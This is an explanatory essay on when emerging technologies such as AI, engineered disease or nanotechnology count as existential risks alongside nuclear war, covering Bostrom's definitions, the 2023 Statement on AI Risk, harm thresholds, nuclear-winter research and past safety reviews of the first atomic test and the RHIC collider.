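# When an emerging technology counts as an existential risk alongside nuclear war

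## What it means to put a technology alongside nuclear war

Nuclear war was the first man-made danger that scientists came to treat as a threat to civilisation as a whole. People still use it as the standard for judging newer possible threats, such as engineered diseases, artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely). Some people who put one of these technologies "alongside" nuclear war mean that it could do as much damage, others mean that a disaster is about as likely, and others mean only that governments should take it as seriously.

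### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom placed existential risks in the remaining cell, for harm that is both global and terminal.

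An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A disaster that people survive can still qualify if humanity never recovers that potential. Bostrom's wording refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans. The difference could matter for AI, because if machines replaced people and flourished, intelligent life from Earth would survive human extinction.

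A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm on a global scale, from which recovery may still be possible. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* applies the term loosely, to anything that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". Wars and plagues have already done so more than once. Bostrom had earlier classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", while warning that this does not mean acceptable. "Civilisation-scale threat" is a convenient term for any danger that could cause a global catastrophe or worse.

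Whether a nuclear war counts as an existential risk depends on its scale. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as one, but not a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, because humanity's potential would survive it. Anyone who compares a technology with nuclear war therefore has to specify the scale of war they mean.

An emerging technology is one whose largest effects are still to come, either because nobody has built it yet (molecular nanotechnology) or because developers are still extending what it can do (AI). The evidence about the worst it could do is mostly forecasts, models and partial precedents.

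Some organisations try to convey such dangers to the public with a risk indicator, which is a published measure, ranking or symbol meant to show how large a danger is or how it is changing. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Every indicator has an inclusion rule, the test its keepers use to decide whether to include a danger. If they haven't written the rule down, outsiders have to infer it from what they include and leave out.

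### Why nuclear weapons became the yardstick

People had imagined the end of humanity long before 1945, mostly in religion and fiction, but the atomic bomb gave the fear a basis in evidence. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) starts with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard told President Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Six years later, Hiroshima and Nagasaki were each destroyed by one bomb, which proved the weapon's power. Within four months, scientists in Chicago who had worked on the bomb were publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about it. In 1955, after both superpowers had tested the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other prominent scientists warned that a war fought with such weapons might end the human race.

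Nuclear states can also be counted, at least roughly. As Bostrom pointed out, making nuclear weapons takes rare radioactive isotopes and large, easily identified plants, while nanotechnology would need neither. Outsiders can therefore tell fairly well who has the bomb and check old predictions against the count. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, considered at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years realistic, and President Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson report that up to 56 states may at some time have had the capability to start a weapons programme. Ten built weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. Most emerging technologies have no comparable count for checking forecasts.

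Finally, only a few people can decide to use nuclear weapons: the leaders of a handful of states and, in a crisis, sometimes a few officers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine wanted to use nuclear weapons in response to what he took for an attack, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, overruled him. (Beard and Bronson misdate this to 1963; the public knew little of it until 2002.) This concentration of power is frightening, but it also makes the danger easy to describe, because a catastrophe would result from a small number of identifiable decisions, and it gives diplomats somebody to negotiate with.

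It is uncertain whether nuclear war would cause human extinction. The bombings of 1945 showed that one weapon can destroy a city, but no one has observed a large nuclear exchange, so there is no demonstration that one would end civilisation, let alone the species. In 2002 Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind, partly because its effects on the climate were poorly understood. Critics who contrast speculative extinction from some new technology with the proven horror of nuclear war are therefore comparing unlike things, since extinction by nuclear war is also a forecast, though one with much stronger evidence behind it.

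### Three claims in one word

A speaker who puts a technology alongside nuclear war may mean that the result would be as bad if things went wrong with the technology. The speaker could also mean that a catastrophe from the technology is about as likely over some period, or that the technology deserves as much public attention in the form of research, money, diplomacy and political time.

The severity of a risk doesn't determine its probability. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been at least as severe as any nuclear war. Physicists now know that the probability was zero. Bostrom still calls it the first human-made existential risk, because decisions depend on the best estimate available at the time, and some doubt remained then. The builders were therefore right to consider the question before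 the test, though nobody needs to consider it now. By contrast, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer did cause damage, but Bostrom classes that damage as endurable.

Two dangers can deserve equal attention without being equally severe or equally likely. Suppose one has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a billion people this century, and the other has a 1 in 800 chance of killing all eight billion. The expected toll is ten million deaths in each case, so a planner who ranks dangers by expected deaths would treat them alike. A planner who agrees with Bostrom that an existential disaster damages human civilisation "for all time to come" would put the extinction risk well ahead, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. Both planners should also consider how much people can reduce each risk. Bostrom treats a risk as more serious when human action can make its probability significantly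 larger or smaller, so a less likely danger that people can still prevent may deserve more work than a likelier one they can barely affect.

Probability is the hardest of the three to compare because there is no agreed estimate of how likely nuclear war is. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war breaking out between 1945 and 2011 was 61%. They add that it is probably too early to say what the chance really was, and that nobody may ever know.

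### The 2023 statement on AI

The best-known use of "alongside" is in the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence, in which the signatories call on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

Read literally, the statement is a call for public attention. The signatories want work on AI risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which already have that standing. They describe the AI risk as one of extinction, but they call the other two "societal-scale" and don't claim that either would be as severe. They give no probability, though the sentence makes little sense unless they think the chance is more than negligible. Making AI risk a priority alongside the other two also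 doesn't imply equal attention, because two priorities can receive very different budgets.

The Center for AI Safety itself went further the same day. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the heading "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers would take as a claim about the size of the danger. In the body of the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". He was calling for equal attention, which is more than the signatories had endorsed. TechTarget took the comparison further still, reporting that the statement "bluntly equates" the danger of AI with that of nuclear war and pandemics.

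Hundreds of people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter a week later. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta had not signed when the release went out. A few signatories had professional knowledge of nuclear weapons, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. The list is good evidence that many well-placed people were worried, but weaker evidence for the comparison with nuclear war, since most of the prominent signatories were AI experts with no special knowledge of nuclear war.

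At least one signatory, the security specialist Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), two days after the statement was published, that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and reasoned that society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparison. The word "alongside" is broad enough that he and a colleague who expects extinction could sign the same sentence and agree only that AI deserves serious effort.

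Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disputed the attention claim in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that no one could yet foresee. If so, they argued, harms AI was already causing, such as widening inequality and strengthening unscrupulous governments and companies, should carry more weight. They granted that extinction could happen, so their argument is only as strong as that 2023 judgement about how far off the danger was.

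Another objection is to the comparison with nuclear war. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella, a fellow at the technology-policy think tank, called the analogy misleading because AI is not primarily a military technology and nobody should try to stop its spread as states have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He considered climate change a closer match, since fossil fuels are also useful, widespread and slow to do their damage, and he found it curious that the sentence left climate change out. Most of this objection concerns remedies. It is a stronger argument against copying nuclear policy than against treating the risks as equally severe, because a technology can be civilian, useful and hard to restrict and still be able to cause a catastrophe. The words "such as" mark pandemics and nuclear war as examples, and the signatories gave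 no rule for deciding whether climate change belongs on the list.

Besides omitting the rule, the sentence does not give a date, specify which AI systems it concerns (the press release mentions "advanced, future" ones), propose any action, or describe the chain of events that would lead from the technology to the catastrophe. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini made this last point in an article that Stuff (2023) republished. He wrote that none of the scenarios he had reviewed gave a specific pathway to extinction, which left readers with a generic alarm and nothing to act on. The Center's website listed eight broad categories of risk, but apart from the use of AI in weapons, he could not see how they would cause human extinction.

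The Center deliberately kept the statement short. It explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their concern. A longer text that described how the catastrophe would happen and how likely it was would probably have lost signatures. But without those details, the statement can't establish whether the comparison is sound.

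### Four conditions

Anyone who wants to defend the comparison in full has to supply what the signatories left out. Equal severity depends on the harm, equal probability on there being a route and on how likely events are to follow it, and a claim on attention also depends on what the technology adds to dangers the world already faces. That gives four conditions:

- Harm: at its worst, the technology could cause a global catastrophe or an existential one.
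- Route: a credible chain of events leads from the technology to that harm, with no step that is impossible or left unexplained.
- Contribution to total danger: the world faces more risk with the technology than without it, whether the technology would cause the catastrophe itself or would make some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive.
- Likelihood: the catastrophe is probable enough, and near enough in time, to compete for attention with a war that could start this year.

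## How much harm is enough

Harm is the first of the four conditions, and nobody has settled how much of it a technology must be able to cause. The published thresholds run from ten million deaths to the end of the species. Some are based on the number of deaths and others on whether the survivors could ever recover, so a nuclear war could meet every threshold for deaths without meeting those for recovery.

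### Thresholds that count deaths

The lowest well-known threshold comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, which gives two reference points. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would fall short of a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if some part of the world escaped it. Bostrom and Cirkovic left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, already treated the upper point as the definition.

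Ten million deaths is a low threshold for a comparison with nuclear war. COVID-19 exceeded it, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Other writers set the threshold as a share of the world's population. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) attributes a threshold of 10% to the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 million deaths, or eighty times the Bostrom and Cirkovic figure. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, also set the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at about 10%, but they count people *affected*, which is much looser. One of their historical examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or at most 6% of the roughly 1.8 billion then alive. The pandemic falls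 short of the threshold if "affected" means killed, but easily meets it if falling ill is enough.

For new technologies, it matters a great deal whether a definition of catastrophe counts people affected or people killed. Grey and Segerie include mass unemployment from automation among the catastrophic risks of AI, and it could well affect 10% of humanity without killing anyone. Someone who then calls both AI and nuclear war "catastrophic" is comparing unemployment with deaths.

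### Thresholds that depend on recovery

In the 2002 grid, Bostrom called a harm "terminal" if it annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Later versions specified how long the harm must last. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, examined the 2008 version, in which an existential risk has to be "transgenerational", affecting the people now alive and every generation that could come to exist. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divided scope more finely, into personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). It divided severity into imperceptible, endurable and crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Only a harm that is both pan-generational and crushing counts as existential. A disaster that ruined the lives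 of everyone now alive but left their grandchildren free to rebuild would be global and crushing, but not existential.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Three outcomes are easy to confuse here:

- **Extinction** leaves no people at all.
- **Collapse** leaves people alive but without working states, trade or industry. It might last thirty years or for ever.
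- **Permanent loss** is the outcome that Bostrom and Ord care about. It includes extinction, and it includes a collapse that nobody ever reverses. It also includes some futures without any collapse, such as a world dictatorship that no one can overthrow.

A large nuclear war could lead to any of the three. Bostrom listed it among the "bangs", sudden disasters that end in extinction, but said some people might survive the war and lose their civilisation. He was unsure whether people living in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. If they survived but never rebuilt, that would be a "crunch", his term for an outcome in which human life continues but its potential is permanently blocked.

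In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why a definition based on extinction alone is inadequate. Humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction can be a catastrophe. As in Bostrom's definition, a successor could also replace humanity without catastrophe, though Greaves requires it to be sentient as well as intelligent. Even with both changes, the definition leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. One of Greaves's examples is an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. The others are a permanent totalitarian regime and a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

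Recovery matters more than the death toll for this test because most of the people at stake have not been born. Suppose a disaster killed 90% of humanity. The 800 million survivors would roughly equal the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. If their descendants rebuilt within a few hundred years, nearly all of the human future would still lie ahead. By contrast, a regime that took power with few deaths and never lost it would spoil that future for everyone who came later. People who hold the strict view can still consider the 7.2 billion deaths important, since their view only requires them to think that many more lives could be still to come.

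### The definitions in US law

The United States has written its own thresholds into statute. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence authorisation law, and its definitions stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. There are three of them:

- An *existential risk* is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".
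- A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".
- *Global catastrophic and existential threats* are threats that, with varying likelihood, may be severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization".

The first definition is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. Both philosophers would call a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuilt an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it would belong to the second category, together with disasters from which people recover in a decade. The second definition sets no numerical threshold, so an official has to judge what "significantly" means. An earlier version, the Senate bill, covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation, according to the summary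 in ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022). Dropping "destroy" probably changes little, since anything that destroyed civilisation would also have harmed it.

The third definition puts emerging technologies beside nuclear war. Congress gave as examples nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change and collisions with asteroids or comets. It also included any danger, deliberate or accidental, that comes from developing or using "emerging technologies". This category has the lowest threshold of the three. The word "or" in the definition means that the failure of critical infrastructure in the United States is enough by itself, so a long national blackout could arguably qualify. An emerging technology therefore shares a legal category with nuclear war without anyone having shown that it could do comparable harm, although *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) notes that the Department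 of Homeland Security has since published the first assessment that the Act requires.

### What nuclear war does to these thresholds

The blast, fire and radiation of a nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets. Whether the deaths would reach a tenth of humanity depends mostly on nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities.

In the proposed mechanism, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the heat carries soot from the fires upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, roughly 12 kilometres up or higher depending on latitude, is above the weather and can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which lifts them further, and winds spread them around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail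 even in countries that were not bombed.

Xia and colleagues (2022), writing in *Nature Food*, estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They considered six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war of the United States and its allies against Russia. They used a climate model to estimate the effect on sunlight, temperature and rain, then fed the results into models of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat) and of ocean fisheries. From these they calculated how many calories would be available in each country after its stored food ran out.

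| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield | Direct deaths (million) | People without food at end of second year (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest case, global calorie production from crops fell by about 7% on average over the first five years. In the largest case, it had fallen by about 90% three to four years after the war.

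The numbers in the last column depend on some harsh assumptions. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, that farmers would not switch to hardier crops, and that each country would feed as many people as it could keep alive while everyone else starved. Trade or better-adapted farming would reduce the toll. But they left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light from damage to the ozone layer, all of which would increase it. The figures are best read as estimates of how many people the remaining food could not support, and only loosely as a forecast of deaths.

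All six nuclear wars in the table pass the 10-million-death threshold on direct deaths alone, but none kills 10% of the world's population unless a famine follows. Even the largest kills 360 million people directly, which is 4.5% of eight billion. Anyone who assumes that nuclear war passes the 10% threshold is therefore also assuming that soot from the war would cause a famine.

Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues, mostly from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, studied the smallest war. Earlier studies had assumed that its hundred 15-kiloton explosions would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million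 tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above the weather. The cooling was much smaller than in the earlier work, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran their climate model with the older assumption that 5 million tonnes of soot start high in the atmosphere, and got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. So the two sides disagree about the fires, but roughly agree about how the soot would affect the climate once it was that high.

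Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who had helped produce the earlier estimates and later co-wrote Xia's paper, published a reply in 2019. They objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled its fire on a suburban part of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. They also thought that the simulated fire was too short, and that the model omitted the heat released when water vapour condenses in a rising plume, which would push the smoke higher. The Los Alamos team defended its result and reported further simulations with more fuel, in which most of the soot still stayed low in the atmosphere.

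Wagman and colleagues (2020) then examined the same war at Lawrence Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, and found that the answer depended on how much fuel the city contained and how long it burned. When fuel was sparse, the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it, but a long fire with dense fuel sent it into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and sunlight could lift it the rest of the way. These results support part of each side's case. They also make the dispute at least partly a matter of measurement, since researchers could survey how much burnable material Karachi or Delhi contains.

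Real fires also provide some evidence. Yu and colleagues (2019) tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017, which rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as sunlight warmed it. This supports the lifting step, but the fires burned forests rather than cities and put much less smoke into the stratosphere than even the smallest of Xia's war scenarios requires.

In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies committee reviewed, at the request of Congress, the chain of effects from the choice of targets to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. The committee found large uncertainties and data gaps throughout, including in the amount of fuel in modern cities and the behaviour of very large urban fires. It did not give its own estimate of the disputed amount of soot, and recommended coordinated comparisons between models.

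It is uncertain whether a war between India and Pakistan would reach the 10% threshold. With 100 small weapons, even Xia's figures put the toll well below 800 million, and if the Los Alamos team is right, cooling would cause little famine. With 250 weapons, the hungry alone would number 926 million if the soot rises as assumed.

A war between the United States and Russia has a much bigger margin. If only a tenth of the assumed 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the result would be close to the 16-million-tonne case. Famine would threaten around 900 million people, on top of 360 million direct deaths, and the war would still meet the threshold. At a thirtieth of the assumed soot, the total would be roughly 600 million, and the war would fall short. The Los Alamos study covered only the small war, so it doesn't show which fraction to expect from the large one. A future arms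 race could also produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the world's plutonium, about two thousand tons, was some ten times what remained in warheads.

None of these studies predicts extinction. Even the worst case in the table leaves more than a billion people with food.

### If a war killed five billion people

A war that killed 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, close to the largest of Xia's estimates, would meet some of the thresholds but not others.

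| Threshold | Does the war pass? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: 10 million deaths | Yes, 500 times over |
| 10% of world population | Yes, with 62.5% dead |
| US law: global catastrophic risk | Yes |
| US law: existential risk | No, unless the 3 billion survivors or their descendants also die out |
| Bostrom: potential permanently and drastically curtailed | Only if the survivors never recover |
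| Ord: longterm potential destroyed | Only if the survivors never recover |

Three billion people is about the population of the world in 1960. The survivors would be hungry and unevenly spread, and many would have no functioning government, but it isn't obvious that they would fail to rebuild. Grey and Segerie note an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. This is a forecast about something that has never happened, so it deserves only modest confidence, but the number of survivors does make permanent collapse harder to believe.

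Greaves offers a way to turn "only if they never recover" into a calculation. Let V be the expected value of humanity's future before the event, V(C) its expected value given the event, and V(X) its expected value if humanity died out painlessly tomorrow. The event is then an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where α stands for "a large fraction". In words, the event must destroy a large fraction of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves thinks that 90% would be a sensible value for α and that 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is itself vague.

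To apply this to the war, we can assume, as simplifications, that a permanent collapse would be almost as bad as extinction and that a full recovery would restore almost all of the future's value. The fraction of the future's expected value that the war destroys is then about equal to the probability that the survivors never recover. If that probability is 2%, the loss is about 2%, far short of either cut-off. The probability would have to be above 50% for the war to pass even the more lenient one.

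So a nuclear war can carry an existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. A 2% chance of losing everything is an enormous risk, but calling nuclear war an existential risk in this sense means only that the worst outcome has some probability, which may be small.

A second imaginary case shows how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose a regime used new technology to take control of the whole world, killed a million people in the process, and had a 60% chance of keeping power forever under terrible conditions. The takeover would kill one five-thousandth as many people as the war and miss both numerical thresholds. But by Greaves's formula with α at 50%, it would be an existential catastrophe if life under the regime was bad enough, while the war would not.

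### Which test to use

"As bad as nuclear war" and "existential" are different tests, and a technology can meet either one without meeting the other. An engineered disease that killed two billion people and then died out would be as bad as many possible nuclear wars, but it would not be existential.

The case for holding new technologies to the stricter test is that the worst disasters would be permanent. People have recovered from plagues and world wars and learned from them, but nobody can learn from a disaster that no one survives, as Grey and Segerie point out. The stricter test also helps set priorities among dangers that would all be appalling. If every threat capable of killing ten million people counts equally, the list becomes long and the few dangers that could end humanity are easy to overlook.

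One difficulty is that no one can observe whether the test has been met. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that everyone outside its inner circle expects to fall within their lifetimes, though its technology has made it permanent. The catastrophe has already happened, but the victims don't know it. People could make the opposite mistake about a ruined world that looked hopeless but recovered after a thousand years. A death toll is also hard to forecast, but someone could eventually count it.

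The test also depends on contested values. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live will find premature extinction enormously bad. Greaves notes that this is less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, and that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad at all. *Democratising Risk* goes further, arguing that the most widely read work in the field largely shares a "techno-utopian" picture of the future, in which failing to reach a maximally technological, posthuman world would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 definition of a crunch fits that description, because it refers to the potential to "develop into posthumanity". A reader who has no wish for posthumanity could accept every fact about a nuclear war and still deny that it was an existential catastrophe. This objection is weaker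 against extinction or a permanent return to subsistence, which people with very different hopes for the future can agree is a loss.

The strict test would also exclude most nuclear wars, including many that would kill hundreds of millions of people, so it is a poor way to judge whether a technology could do as much harm as nuclear war. The 10% threshold, applied to deaths rather than people affected, is more sensible for that purpose. It is high enough to exclude COVID-19 and low enough to include a full-scale nuclear war on most assumptions about soot. It also doesn't require predictions about the next thousand years. But those who invoke extinction, as the signatories of the 2023 statement did, have chosen the stricter test, and a scenario with billions of survivors who could rebuild does not meet it.

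## Is there a credible route to catastrophe

The comparison with nuclear war is credible only if someone describes, step by step, how the technology would cause harm on that scale. A scenario with a high death toll isn't enough, because whoever writes the scenario chooses the number.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides a route to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one of its examples, the hazard is an AI model that can help people make biological weapons, the event is the release of such a weapon, and the consequence is mass death. Most of the work is in specifying the steps that connect these stages. Chin complains that warnings of human extinction from AI mostly lack these steps, as Cristianini had said of the 2023 statement.

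The early steps on the route from nuclear war to catastrophe are documented, and the main doubts are about soot and famine. For a technology that nobody has built, nearly every step depends on theory, so critics can demand evidence that can't exist yet, and people who raise the alarm can include steps that nobody can check.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air rested on a specific mechanism. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A hot enough explosion might fuse some of them, and the energy might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more, until the reaction spread around the world.

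In August 1946 three physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote a report for the Los Alamos laboratory on why a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with how fast the air would lose it, because the reaction dies out if the losses exceed the gains. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent to it.

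Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with one another, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that fusion happened about as often as the size of the nuclei would allow, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. Even then, the air lost more energy than fusion produced at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. To reach the temperatures where the margin was smallest, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air tens of metres in radius, far beyond the capacity of any bomb then under consideration. In a ball that large, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

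The report's conclusion was less absolute than most retellings suggest. As the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, the report ends by conceding that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere. It calls further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The scientists also finished the report a year after the first atomic test. The blog leaves unresolved whether they had used the same reasoning before the test, though Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then required extrapolating further from known facts. He may have exaggerated the earlier doubt to make his confidence about the hydrogen bomb more persuasive.

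Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the wartime project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report that would yield such a figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists had found a step in the route that could not happen, given what they knew of physics, rather than estimating a small probability.

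Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Knowing how far real conditions are from those this catastrophe would require is much more reassuring than failing to think of a way it could happen.

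### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces the main safety controversy to the physicist Frank Wilczek's attempt to reassure people who feared the collider might create a black hole. Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that collisions could produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported on it.

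Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the dangers for Brookhaven. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) covered strangelets, black holes and a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. It dealt mostly with strangelets, which would be lumps of "strange matter" containing a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

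For that to happen, four things would have to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches had found no sign of any in the universe.
- Very small lumps of it also last long enough to be dangerous. Theory suggested that surface effects would make them unstable.
- The most stable lumps have a negative charge. Theory strongly favoured a positive one, which would repel nuclei and make the lump harmless.
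- A collision of heavy nuclei can produce such a lump. Theory and earlier experiments suggested that violent collisions were a poor way to make one.

Jaffe and colleagues considered these theoretical arguments sufficient, but they also looked for natural experiments because physicists could not predict the properties of strange matter precisely. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. In that time, roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The natural evidence that collisions would not trigger the change in empty space was stronger still. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹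 in its lifetime.

The lunar evidence has a gap because when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the debris flies off at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost standing still. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets made there would eventually be absorbed by new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, dangerous strangelets must be rare too. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might live long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before any star could absorb it. Dar and his co-authors conceded that one could always invent an "ad hoc" hypothesis to defeat a safety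 argument.

Kent complained that these limits were far too weak to reassure the public by themselves, and that the physicists had initially presented them as if they were enough. The main limit that Dar and colleagues gave was a chance of less than 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The weakest limit derived from the Moon was 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues said that even looser limits, including one of about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent acknowledged that these were upper limits and not estimates, so nobody had shown that the collider would kill anyone on average.

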